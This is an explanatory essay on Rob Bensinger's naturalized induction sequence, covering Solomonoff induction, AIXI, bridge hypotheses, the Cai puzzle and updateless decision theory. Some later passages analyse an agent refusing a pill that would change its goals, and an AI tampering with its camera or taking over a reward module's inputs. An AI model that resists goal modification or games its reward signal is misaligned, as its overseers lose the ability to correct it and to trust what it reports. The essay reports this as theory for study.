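# Rob Bensinger's Naturalized Induction Sequence and the Idea of Bridge Hypotheses

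## The five posts and the theory they criticise

Naturalized induction is an open problem in the theory of artificial intelligence. The problem is how to design a method of learning from data in which the learner treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as physical parts of the world. Rob Bensinger described it in five posts on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, between December 2013 and March 2014. The posts criticise Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction, and AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on it. Bensinger grants that nobody could ever build AIXI and questions instead whether it is the right ideal to approximate.

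### Origin and order of the posts

Bensinger got the problem from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the safety of advanced AI. At a strategy meeting on 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky named describing "a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI" as a next task, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January. Friendly AI was his term for an AI that would reliably act in humanity's interest.

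In a comment under the first post, Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained how the series was written. Yudkowsky posted his thoughts on the problem on Facebook and answered questions there for several hours. Bensinger organised the material into a series and wrote drafts, and several people, including Yudkowsky, commented heavily until the drafts were fit to publish. Muehlhauser said the aim was to get open problems written up using as little of Yudkowsky's time as possible, and that journal articles might follow. One reader in the same thread regretted that the Facebook posts had since disappeared, so it is now hard to tell exactly which arguments are Yudkowsky's and which are Bensinger's.

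People outside this circle also read the drafts. Under the last post, *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger thanked Alex Mennen and Nisan Stiennon for their reviews and cautioned that reviewers did not necessarily endorse everything in it. Three researchers who worked on AIXI read drafts of the last two posts, and Bensinger put their comments online without their names. One found the critique far more thoughtful than most but thought it read "like a raw transcript of some live conversation".

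Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, posted on 23 December 2013, introduces bridge hypotheses, an agent's revisable beliefs about how its experiences correspond to physical states in its model of the world. It announces *Bridge Collapse* as the next post, but *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* came first, on 25 January 2014. That post discusses doubts about whether an agent needs such beliefs, and credits several of the doubts to named readers. *Bridge Collapse* followed on 18 February, *Solomonoff Cartesianism* on 2 March and *The Problem with AIXI* on 18 March. These later posts introduce Hutter's picture of agent and environment as two separate machines, and the anvil problem, the worry that AIXI cannot foresee that a blow to its hardware would end its experience.

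The sequence page, Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020), puts *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* third, after *Bridge Collapse*. The order matters little, since that post builds only on the first one. More importantly, the series stops early. In the comments under *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger told a reader that the last couple of posts would cover how to formalise "world", so that an AI's hypotheses could describe places it inhabits instead of programs it communicates with. The sequence page has no such posts, but refers readers to a follow-up by Nate Soares, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

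### The problem as Bensinger states it

Bensinger frames naturalized induction as the task of designing an algorithm that makes accurate predictions from data. The algorithm must also treat itself, its inputs and its hypotheses as "reducible to its physical posits", which are the basic things that exist according to its own theory. Suppose the algorithm is a program on a computer with a camera, and its theory describes a world of atoms. With a solution, the program could consider that it is a pattern of charge in certain chips, that its latest picture is a pattern of voltage in the camera's cable, and that its hypotheses sit in memory cells that a strong magnet could alter. More broadly, the task is to find a workable way for something to reason about a world that wholly contains it.

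By contrast, Bensinger calls a reasoner Cartesian if it assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment. The name refers to Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. Solomonoff induction is the standard idealised example of a Cartesian reasoner.

A companion wiki entry, *Naturalized Induction*, by Bensinger and others, breaks the problem into five parts:

- finding where approximations of AIXI fail
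- choosing a formal language for hypotheses
- deciding how exotic a physics those hypotheses must be able to describe
- setting priors for bridge hypotheses
- allowing for what a reasoner can infer from the fact that it exists

The published posts work almost entirely on the first and fourth of these. The missing posts on "world" would have belonged to the second.

### Priors, hypothesis spaces and updating

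Solomonoff induction is a form of Bayesian reasoning, which has three ingredients. The hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses to which the learner can give any probability. The prior is the probability that each of them has before any data arrive. Bayes' rule then says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of data *D*:

$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

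A learner might have two hypotheses about a machine that prints a row of 0s and 1s. Either the machine prints only 1s, or a fair coin decides each digit. The learner gives "only 1s" a prior probability of 0.2 and the coin 0.8. The machine then prints 1, 1, 1, which has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing both by their sum, 0.3, gives the new probabilities, 2/3 for "only 1s" and 1/3 for the coin. The learner now expects another 1 with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6.

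But suppose the machine actually repeats the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0 forever. The first 0 rules out "only 1s", and from then on the learner is certain of the coin hypothesis, even if the pattern recurs a million times. The true hypothesis lies outside the learner's hypothesis space, so it effectively has a prior of zero, and because Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, its probability stays at zero.

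A designer has to choose a prior. Bensinger points out in a note to *Building Phenomenological Bridges* that an agent with an undefined prior fails to work, much like a calculator with no specified rules for arithmetic. The agent does not fall back on a reasonable default, such as equal odds for heads and tails.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff's answer to the danger of leaving out the truth was to leave out almost nothing. The hypothesis space of Solomonoff induction contains every program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Each program is a string of bits, and a program of length *l* bits gets the weight 2 to the power of minus *l*. One extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a row of digits *x* is then

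$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here *U* is the universal machine, *p* is a program, ℓ(*p*) is its length, and the star means that the output begins with *x* and may continue after it. The method runs every program, keeps those whose output starts with the digits seen so far, and adds up their weights. The probability that a 1 comes next is *M*(*x*1) divided by *M*(*x*), where *x*1 is the row *x* with a 1 on the end. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

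A program either prints the observed digits or does not, so updating here only eliminates programs. Suppose the machine of the earlier example has printed 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and only two programs survive. One has 10 bits and repeats "1110" for ever. The other has 13 bits and prints the same eight digits, then only 0s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the next digit is a 1 with probability 8/9. Infinitely many programs actually survive, including long ones that merely store the observed digits and print them back. Those programs replace the coin hypothesis when the data have no pattern. Some surviving programs print *x* and then keep running without printing anything more, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 add up to slightly less than 1 unless one rescales them.

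Theorists took this scheme seriously because there is a provable limit on how often it predicts badly. Suppose that some program of 1,000 bits generates the true row of digits. No observation will ever eliminate that program, so *M*(*x*) can never fall below 2 to the power of minus 1,000. But each time the method gives the digit that arrives a probability of one half or less, *M*(*x*) shrinks by at least half. This can happen at most 1,000 times, even in an infinite row. The learner does not need to know the program, or even what kind of rule to look for.

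However, no computer can carry out the method, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will go on to print the required digits. No computable substitute could offer the same guarantee either. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the digit the predictor rates as less likely. The predictor then does badly on every digit, even though a program not much longer than the predictor generates the whole row.

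In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) counts this as one of two well-known problems with the theory. The other is that the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The usual response is that the priors of different machines converge as data accumulate. A translator of fixed length turns programs for one machine into programs for another, so the two sets of weights differ by at most a fixed factor.

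### AIXI and AIXItl

Solomonoff induction only predicts. AIXI also acts. Its life consists of numbered cycles, and in each one it performs an action *a* and receives from the environment an observation *o* (a camera image, say, coded as a number) and a reward *r*, another number, which a human operator might control. A hypothesis is now a program *q* that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. In cycle *k*, with *m* as the last cycle that counts, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

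$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_k+\cdots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum, which is Solomonoff's, adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce both the entire past and one imagined future. The bracket before it holds the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last. Multiplying the two scales each possible future's reward by the total weight of the programs that produce it.

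The alternating sums and maxima to the left work backwards from cycle *m* to cycle *k*. Each sum runs over every observation and reward that might arrive in a cycle, giving a weighted average. Each "max" picks the best action for a cycle, given everything that would have happened by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action instead of its value. AIXI performs that action, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the calculation. Programs that failed to predict what arrived drop out of the last sum.

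Suppose AIXI has one cycle left and two surviving programs, of 10 and 12 bits. The shorter program carries four times the weight of the longer. Pressing the left button earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct, and pressing the right button earns 3 if the longer one is correct. Otherwise the reward is zero. AIXI multiplies each reward by the program's weight, which gives 4 × 1 for left and 1 × 3 for right, so it presses left. If the right button's reward were 5, AIXI would press right, even though it considers the longer program four times less likely to be correct.

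AIXI inherits the uncomputability of Solomonoff induction, so Hutter defined a computable relative, AIXItl, which limits the length of programs to *l* bits and their running time to *t* steps per cycle. Each program is a complete way of choosing actions and also outputs an estimate of future reward. AIXItl first searches formal proofs, up to some maximum length, for programs that provably never overestimate this reward. It discards those longer than *l* bits and cuts off any that exceed *t* steps in a cycle. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and performs the action with the highest estimate. This takes on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle, which is more than 10^300 for programs of up to 1,000 bits. Because the number is finite, a large enough universe could contain an AIXItl, as *The Problem with AIXI* notes. Bensinger uses AIXItl whenever an argument needs an agent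 that could physically exist.

AIXI could not run on any possible hardware, but it appealed as an ideal of intelligence because it joined two theories that each seemed complete. Decision theory already covered how to act in a known environment, which is to calculate the expected reward of every plan and choose the best. Solomonoff's weights added a way to form expectations about an unknown environment. The resulting definition fits on one line and mentions no particular task, so it covers chess, medical diagnosis and steering a robot. Hutter also proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. For these reasons, researchers in the field described AIXI as a mathematical solution to the problem of general AI, with only the engineering of good approximations left to do. Others made the more modest claim that it defined optimal behaviour given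 unlimited computation, and so was a useful standard for judging real algorithms.

AIXI's critics also saw merit in it. Bensinger credits it with bringing rigour to the discussion of general AI. In a comment under *Bridge Collapse*, Yudkowsky judged that Hutter and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber were much closer to describing a naturalized AI for a computer of unlimited power than Eurisko was to AIXI. Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s, rewrote its own rules of thumb in a largely ad hoc way.

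## Cai: linking experience to a model of the world

Each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction is a program that outputs the data directly, so there is no need to work out what a world would look like to an agent inside it. To test a hypothesis about atoms, which outputs no data itself, an agent also needs a belief about what it would see if the hypothesis were true. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces such beliefs through a puzzle about colours.

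### The colour puzzle

An imaginary agent called Cai sees cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y) in groups of four, and has to predict the next group:

CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai starts out believing that its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that all change together, step by step, under fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, black or grey. Cai thinks it is the black tile in the centre. Tiles don't affect each other diagonally, so Cai can sense only its four direct neighbours and has to infer the corners. It guesses that the four colours in each group come from those neighbours, in the order south, west, north, east. Bensinger uses "believes" loosely, to mean that Cai weighs predictions and picks actions as though it had these beliefs.

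He gives two hypotheses that fit the data. Under Hypothesis A, the link between tiles and colours is simple: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The rules of change are more complicated:

- Neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades.
- As an exception, a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey tile on the opposite side turns black.
- A black tile with white tiles on two opposite sides turns white.
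- As an exception, that black tile stays black if it touches a third white tile.

Under A, the bottom row and the centre are now black, the upper-right corner is grey, and the other tiles are white. The north tile has white on its left and grey on its right, so it turns black. The east tile has grey above it and black below, so the first exception does not apply. It swaps shades with the corner and turns grey. The west tile touches no grey and stays white, and the south tile stays black. Cai's tile has white to the west and east, but it touches a third white tile to the north, so it stays black. The neighbours are now black, white, black and grey, and Cai should see CYCM.

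Hypothesis B's only physical rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles exchange shades. The link to experience is the same as in A, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. Bensinger describes the present grid as similar to A's, but with a grey tile in the upper-left corner. The upper-right corner must also be grey, because the east tile has just gone from grey to white and could only have exchanged with the corner above it. One grey tile must also be able to exchange with two white neighbours at once, or the single grey corner at the second step could not have turned both the north and east tiles grey at the third. Both corners now exchange with their white neighbours, so the west, north and east tiles all turn grey. The northern grey tile looks cyan, and Cai should see CMCM.

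The table shows both hypotheses at all five steps. The bottom row and the centre are always black, and any other tile not listed is white.

| Step | Colours seen | Tiles under A | Tiles under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | CYYY | upper right grey | upper right grey |
| 3 | CYCM | north black, east grey | north and east grey |
| 4 (now) | CYYY | upper right grey | both upper corners grey |
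| 5 (predicted) | CYCM or CMCM | north black, east grey (CYCM) | west, north and east grey (CMCM) |

B's prediction depends on a corner that Cai cannot see. If the upper-left tile were black, B's rules would fit the first four groups equally well, but the next group would be CYCM.

### Trading physics against bridges

Each hypothesis has a physical part, which describes the tiles, and a bridge hypothesis, which links the tiles to the colours Cai perceives. A has the simpler bridge hypothesis, while B has the simpler physical part. Bensinger does not choose between them and acknowledges that Cai may need more data to rule out either. Until it has that data, Cai's expectations depend on its prior.

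Cai's predictions can depend heavily on that prior, as an invented example shows. Suppose A needs 30 bits to describe its physics and 6 to describe its bridge, while B needs 14 and 20. The totals are 36 and 34 bits, so Solomonoff's weighting gives B 4 times A's prior weight. If these are the only two candidates, Cai expects magenta from the west with probability 0.8. If the designer distrusts elaborate bridges and counts each bridge bit double, the totals become 42 and 54 bits, and A gets 4,096 times B's weight. Cai is then almost certain that the west will look yellow, though it has seen the same colours.

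Bensinger gives no formula for the right balance, but he describes what goes wrong at either extreme. If an agent penalizes complicated bridges too little, it can justify believing that the universe is a single apricot. Each atom of the apricot gets its own bridge to some complex experience, so the physics can be very simple while the bridges account for all the complexity of the experiences. If the agent requires bridges to be extremely simple, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because its bridge then only has to state that whatever exists is experienced. Cai's world would contain patches of cyan and yellow, with no corner tiles behind them to explain why the patches change.

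One commenter argued that evidence would lead an agent away from the first extreme, using an example from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. An agent might believe that it is a rock, and have an elaborate code that translates the positions of the rock's atoms into its experiences so far. Because the code is tailored to past experiences, it will fail on the next few, and an agent that learns at all will give it up. This seems right for such a code. But a bridge could also contain the real laws of the world and use those to predict experiences, with the rock or apricot playing no part in the predictions. That bridge would keep predicting correctly, so only a prior could count against it.

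### Type errors and bridge axioms

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data given a hypothesis. Bensinger argues that an agent with a model of the world faces a "type error" when it tries to calculate this probability. In programming, a type error occurs when an operation receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word instead of a number. Cai's hypotheses are about tiles and its data are colours, so Cai cannot compare them without a rule for converting one into the other. Calling the tiles themselves cyan, yellow and magenta would not help, because a hypothesised cyan tile is still different from a perceived patch of cyan, and under B a magenta tile to the north would look cyan.

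Designers could avoid uncertainty about the conversion by building in a bridge axiom, a link that the agent can never revise. Bensinger objects that the designers are themselves uncertain how an AI's perceptions arise from physics, so fixing the link would not justify the agent's certainty about it. If Cai had A's bridge as an axiom and then saw CMCM, A would be refuted, but B would have a prior of zero, so Cai would have to look for stranger and stranger physics to save a mistaken bridge. The danger is greater if the agent's hardware is likely to change, since a link that was correct for the old camera may be wrong for the new one.

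The argument works well against a detailed axiom, such as one that assumes quantum field theory is the final truth. But it cannot remove every fixed assumption, because an agent that revises its bridge hypotheses still does so within a built-in hypothesis space, which a designer also has to choose.

Bridge hypotheses also link experience to the agent's own hardware. A single black tile could not carry out Cai's computations, so either they happen outside the grid or the world is more complicated than Cai thinks. Humans were in a similar position. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people had to open heads and use microscopes to learn that brains process information. An AI might examine its transistors in the same way and find that each has a positive or a negative voltage. It would still need one bridge hypothesis, about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its experience.

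An agent can also use data that doesn't come from its senses. For example, an agent that can tell how much memory it is using learns that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. Other bridges link a decision to the behaviour that follows, or identify an experience with a physical state.

Bensinger connected this to the hard problem of consciousness, the philosopher David Chalmers's question of why physical processes in a brain come with experience. On Bensinger's account, people notice a hard problem because minds represent their experiences and the physical world in different types. One reader thought this spoiled a good post. The reader argued that Chalmers would not be convinced, because he believes there is more to explain than any reduction can capture, and that the argument about induction did not need a second dispute. Bensinger replied that the problem was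 real, hard and relevant, and that he had said nothing Chalmers would have to reject.

The reader has a point about strategy, because the case for bridge hypotheses does not depend on consciousness. Another commenter said that when they introspected, they found no "experience", only a chain of causes from retina to action. Bensinger replied that what he calls perceptions and beliefs can be unconscious, and that an agent does not need to be able to introspect on its bridge hypotheses.

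### Whether an agent needs bridges

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward". A permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses makes it easy to penalise one kind too heavily, as in the sum above. A scheme that suits one kind of brain may fail when the agent extends its visual system onto new hardware and has unfamiliar kinds of experience. Neither the programmers nor a young AI will know how every possible mind's experiences relate to physics, so they would have to hope that wrong bridge hypotheses lead to quick corrections.

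Bridge hypotheses also look suspiciously like mind-body dualism, and a reader, Alex Flint, had raised a similar worry. If the world is purely physical, a perfectly informed agent's beliefs should presumably look like the world, with no separate category for sensations. Bensinger answers that the agent can stop believing in two kinds of thing and still use two kinds of representation. He compares this to walking, where having only one Earth to walk on doesn't mean that one leg is best. The sciences of mind have likewise weakened dualism, but people still use mental concepts.

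He supports this by removing the parts of Cai one at a time. Without expectations, Cai sees colours but never considers what they predict. Without perceptions, its world-models never change. With both but no bridge, it collects data and discards them, because nothing connects them to its beliefs. Bensinger allows that a single process might serve as both perception and expectation, but he does not know what it would look like.

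A commenter under the first post had already described an agent that seems to escape this argument. If Cai writes its hypotheses in Python, it could write A as a program that models tiles and then converts them to colours, or as one that predicts colours directly. Both versions always give the same predictions, and the second has no type error. The commenter concluded that bridges are convenient for minds that are good at picturing objects, but not logically necessary.

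The commenter is right about prediction. Solomonoff induction works in just this way, and Bensinger's third case does not apply to it, because a program that prints colours can be compared with the data immediately. It also avoids the choice between single and double counting, since there is only one program to measure. Bensinger claims only that bridges are necessary for induction over models of the world. The colour-only program has no tile that Cai could identify as itself. This matters only if Cai needs to reason about changes to its own body, a question Bensinger takes up in later posts.

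Two readers of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* suggested other ways to avoid bridge hypotheses. Manfred imagined an agent that "knows" only about the world and records every perception as a change in its model. Squark suggested a formalism that starts with an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules. Neither design separates physical hypotheses from bridge hypotheses, but each still needs something to determine which perception corresponds to which state of the model.

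### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) was the only framework Bensinger thought might safely avoid bridges. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy from inputs to actions and does not revise its beliefs as data arrive, so it has no hypotheses to update and no need to connect data to them. Bensinger said he did not understand UDT well enough to judge whether it solved his problem.

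Under the first post, Vladimir Slepnev had explained how he thought a UDT agent would find itself in a world. Wei Dai, who had proposed UDT, endorsed the explanation. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent has a prior over programs for whole worlds. One such program might be a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent. Nothing in the program marks out which part is the agent.
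2. The agent also knows its own source code, as a program with inputs and outputs.
3. It tries to prove theorems of the form "if the agent program implements this mapping from inputs to outputs, then the world program behaves in this way".
4. To prove one, it may find events in the world program that it can interpret as inputs and outputs, where the second provably depend on the first in the way its own program specifies. It ends up finding its transistors, though it did not know beforehand what a transistor was.
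5. It adopts the mapping whose consequences it values most.

Suppose the agent has one input and one output, each either 0 or 1. There are then four mappings: always 0, always 1, copy the input, or reverse it. The agent looks for a theorem about each mapping and picks the mapping with the best result. If the world contains several copies of the agent, the theorems cover what all of them do, so the copies can coordinate even when they receive different inputs.

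Slepnev also pointed out a serious problem. The agent judges outcomes in the world program, so its designer has to specify its goals at the base level of reality. People know how they perceive a paperclip, but not how to describe one at that level. One reader suggested a module that recognises and counts paperclips, with large penalties for tampering with it. The reply was that goals in UDT must be a closed mathematical expression that does not refer to perception. The designer would therefore need a mathematical model of how agents get their perceptions, including what happens when someone copies the module. Even then, the AI might take over the module's inputs instead of doing useful work.

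Another reader proposed stating goals in a language and adding a function that interprets that language in each model of physics. The word "me" would refer to some billiard balls in a Newtonian model and a region of the wavefunction in a quantum one. A commenter answered that the big problem was defining the function. Such a function looks a lot like a bridge, so UDT may just move the difficulty from the agent's beliefs to its goals.

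In a later thread of the series, Dai asked whether Bensinger was spending a lot of time on a problem that someone had already solved. He argued that logical facts have physical consequences. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, implies that no physical computer searching for a counterexample will ever find one. A decision algorithm's output is also a logical fact, so an agent can ask what would happen in the world if its algorithm gave a certain output. The agent may be unsure whether a physical system really runs that algorithm, just as it may be unsure whether a computer is really searching for counterexamples. Dai saw no need for a special theory of agents and their experiences. Bensinger replied that it would be extremely good news if UDT worked, but that he and several others could not yet tell whether it solved the problem or restated it.

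Yudkowsky accepted that UDT might answer part of the question about bridges, but gave three reasons for not calling it a full solution. First, the version he could write as an equation chooses among mappings from sensory sequences to actions, so it takes the boundary of the senses as given. Second, an agent should see that a policy for one description of its senses implies a policy for any equivalent description, but UDT leaves this to a "math intuition module" that nobody has built. Third, UDT does not supply a prior over universes or a way to identify processes in a universe that match the agent's own computation. It also does not explain how an agent could reason about a world too large to simulate atom by atom, or how an agent made of parts could modify itself.

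Dai makes a good case that recognising an algorithm in a physical system is a general problem, which agents face even when their own experiences are not involved. However, the argument does not provide a method for solving it. On the evidence of this exchange, UDT offered a promising way to restate the bridge problem but still lacked the hardest step.

### Finding the agent in a world model

In *Naturalized Induction – a Challenge for Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld questioned whether that step has a correct answer. He suspected that claims about whether a physical process implements a given algorithm cannot be objectively true or false, because there seems to be no way to test them.

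He also showed that an agent's choices can depend on the answer. Suppose that exactly one of two possible worlds is real, and each contains a similar agent with a button. Pressing it produces 1 unit of value in the first world and a loss of 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. If the agent in the second world could also be you, then at equal odds pressing the button has an expected value of −24.5, so you should not press it. If that agent could not be you, your existence proves that the first world is real, and pressing is safe.

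Oesterheld considered a way for the agent to avoid deciding which physical objects are instances of itself. The agent pretends to be a non-physical entity attached to every possible world, and chooses according to how its decision correlates with events there. But it then also refuses to press the button when the second world obviously contains no copy of it, and Oesterheld was unsure what to make of this. A commenter said that UDT already did this. Oesterheld replied that, as he understood it, UDT had no full formal specification and relied on an unspecified mathematical intuition module, which was also one of Yudkowsky's complaints.

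The same post discusses a more practical test, under which a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. Oesterheld thought this was a step in the right direction but saw two problems. First, no single number captures how two variables depend on each other, so the test does not directly yield a probability that the process implements the program. Second, two programs can give the same output while working very differently inside. For example, merge sort, which splits a list and recombines the sorted parts, always gives the same result as insertion sort, which puts items in place one by one.

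He returned to the subject on 22 October 2017 with a proposal that Treutlein (2017) shared on the AI Alignment Forum the following month, in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*. Behaviourism in psychology studied outward behaviour and set inner states aside. A behaviourist test for agents would likewise look in the world model for something that acts as the agent would, whatever its internal workings. Such a test could not distinguish the two sorting programs. That may be acceptable if the agent only wants to predict the results of its choice, since both programs would make the same choice. It is harder to accept if the agent wants to predict its own experiences, because two systems that behave alike might have different experiences.

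## Alice and Everett: an agent modelled as separate from its environment

Cai needs bridge hypotheses because its data and its hypotheses are of different types. *Bridge Collapse* opens with TALE-SPIN, a 1976 AI that distinguished too few types. It made up stories by working out how characters would respond to their problems. In one story, a thirsty ant called Henry walked to a river bank where his friend Bill Bird was sitting and slipped into the river. The story ended with the words "Gravity drowned."

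The story-generating program TALE-SPIN treated falling like being carried, so "Henry fell into the river" became "gravity moved Henry into the river", which put gravity in the river too. A nearby friend could rescue Henry, but gravity had no friends and nothing in the program's data implied that it could swim, so the program concluded that gravity drowned. Bensinger wants an AI to neglect such ideas by default, which requires it to distinguish forces from characters. But a distinction can also be too rigid, and he argues that theorists of general AI have drawn the one between agent and environment too rigidly.

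### Two machines that exchange bits

In Hutter's cybernetic agent model, the agent and its environment are two machines that affect each other only by exchanging symbols. In Bensinger's version, they are Turing machines called Alice and Everett. Alice is the agent someone wants to build, and Everett is everything else that matters to its success. Each machine follows a fixed list of rules to read from an input tape, write to an output tape, and do its calculations on a work tape. The machines take turns, and each bit one writes to its output tape appears on the other's input tape.

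Suppose Alice considers four hypotheses about Everett and gives each a probability of 25%. Alice writes a 1, and Everett replies with a 1.

| Hypothesis about Everett | Reply to 0 | Reply to 1 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Always writes 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Copies its input | 0 | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Reverses its input | 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

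If Alice's goal is to receive 1s, it will now write 1 forever, because both surviving hypotheses predict a 1 in reply to every 1. Writing a 0 would show which of the two is true, but Alice might not receive a 1 in reply. With more hypotheses, Alice could do well against more kinds of Everett. Researchers who follow Solomonoff look for the program that does well against the widest range of Everetts.

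### What Alice cannot represent

Every hypothesis in the table predicts only the next bit Everett will send. A real environment can do other things to a machine, such as rewriting its work tape so that "always writes 0" has a probability of 100%. Alice has no hypothesis that describes this event, so it cannot expect the change, guard against it, or suspect afterwards that it happened. Alice also cannot consider that a pill might erase its memories, or that falling into a volcano would harm it other than by sending it unwelcome bits. Bensinger thinks people tend to overlook this gap because they find such possibilities easy to imagine.

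Bensinger calls an agent Cartesian if it can model itself only as separate from its environment. Alice's data correspond to Descartes's mind, and the supposed causes of the data correspond to matter. Bensinger considers the distinction between data and hypotheses basic to reasoning, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that the data, and the reasoner that receives them, have no physical description. Alice's single bridge axiom is that she perceives a 0 when Everett sends a 0 and a 1 when Everett sends a 1. Replacing this axiom with uncertain bridge hypotheses would help only if some of them allowed for interactions other than exchanging bits.

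A more realistic model would let Everett do anything after reading Alice's bit, including smashing Alice. An even better model would put Alice inside Everett, as a part of the environment that obeys the same laws as the rest. One could still call some region "the agent", but its border would be chosen for convenience and might move.

In a note, Bensinger separates Cartesianism from the anvil problem. Descartes believed that the mind is distinct from the body and can exist without it, but an agent could make the first mistake without the second. It might expect its stream of data to end one day but be unable to connect that end with damage to a circuit board. AIXI has both problems. A naturalized reasoner would be much less likely to have the anvil problem.

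### Cai with a body

An agent can have a detailed picture of the physical world without being naturalized. Cai's tiles could serve as Everett's work tape, and a simple code could turn Cai's colours into bits, with cyan as 01, magenta as 10 and yellow as 11. This Cartesian Cai might understand its grid perfectly and still expect to keep seeing colours after every tile in its brain had changed. It could not suppose that a modification would make it smell its surroundings instead of seeing them, because no sequence of colours is a smell or an absence of perception.

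Naturalized Cai models itself as a block of tiles in a larger grid, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right. Its goal is to turn as many tiles as possible grey. Bensinger describes how it would come to protect the sensor, though nobody programmed it to value sensors. Cai has a bridge hypothesis that links its perceptions to the middle-left tile, and it knows that its actions depend on its perceptions. If the sensor failed, Cai's beliefs would no longer reliably match the grid, its motor would act on bad information, and the world would contain fewer grey tiles.

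The same reasoning applies to the motor and the part of Cai's brain that holds its goal. A pill that altered that part of the brain would produce a Cai that no longer made grey tiles, so the present Cai has a reason to refuse it. Cai also has a reason not to give itself absurd priors. It does not need a complete model of itself for this, but it must believe that it is better than chance at producing grey tiles. The designers of a Cartesian agent would instead have to foresee each danger and teach the agent to avoid the perceptions that usually precede it. Bensinger acknowledges that the comparison is informal and that nobody had worked out, even in principle, how bridge hypotheses should function.

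The commenter PhilGoetz asked whether the problem arises only in odd cases, such as someone inserting bits into a brain. He argued that most humans are Cartesians and manage anyway, so he wanted an example from ordinary life. An earlier comment by V_V suggests an answer. Even people who say they believe in supernatural souls know that drugs, injuries and illness can change how they think. Someone who arranges a lift home before drinking is predicting that a chemical will impair their future judgement, which Alice could not do. So people who hold a Cartesian philosophy may not be Cartesian in Bensinger's sense.

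### Objections to the diagnosis

Adele_L suggested that the blind spot might be useful for safety. A Cartesian AI looking for more computing power might find its own hardware, reprogram it, and destroy itself, which would stop an overambitious system. Developers could also have such an AI design its successor, switch it off, and check the design before building it. Bensinger replied that a Cartesian AI meant to improve itself would probably break, because it has no hypotheses about self-modification. He worried less that Cartesian designs would be dangerous than that they would waste careful researchers' time while a careless project succeeded by other means. Yudkowsky added that an AI which rewrites itself in an ad hoc way has no stable properties that anyone could specify. He thought a cleanly designed system has to understand how it works before it can change itself reliably.

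Another weakness of the fuse idea is that a Cartesian AI can't be relied on to damage itself in time unless someone can predict when it will do so. Adele_L pointed out that such an AI might still care about the world and try to maximise paperclips according to its model. Bensinger agreed, and mentioned that Alex Mennen had designed a Cartesian agent with preferences over its environment. But such an agent might tamper with its own camera, believing that this created real paperclips. Bensinger did not understand these mistakes well enough to predict them.

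V_V argued that Bensinger had conflated two problems. The first is how to learn by trial and error when some errors are irreversible, such as dropping an anvil on your own head. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, knew this problem well and usually avoided it by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. V_V doubted that it had a general solution, because a learner needs either supervision or prior knowledge of its particular environment. The second problem is how to choose actions that may alter the agent itself. V_V thought this was easier, because a computable agent can include itself in its model of the environment.

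Like Alice, Naturalized Cai cannot learn from its own experience that anvils are fatal. But it could watch an anvil crush a similar machine and conclude that an anvil would destroy it too, if its prior let it generalise from that machine to itself. V_V made the related point that an ordinary agent can treat "destroys me" as a state in which it can no longer earn rewards. Bensinger replied that foreseeing death is only part of the task. A naturalized agent should be able to learn anything useful about the physical conditions of its own computations.

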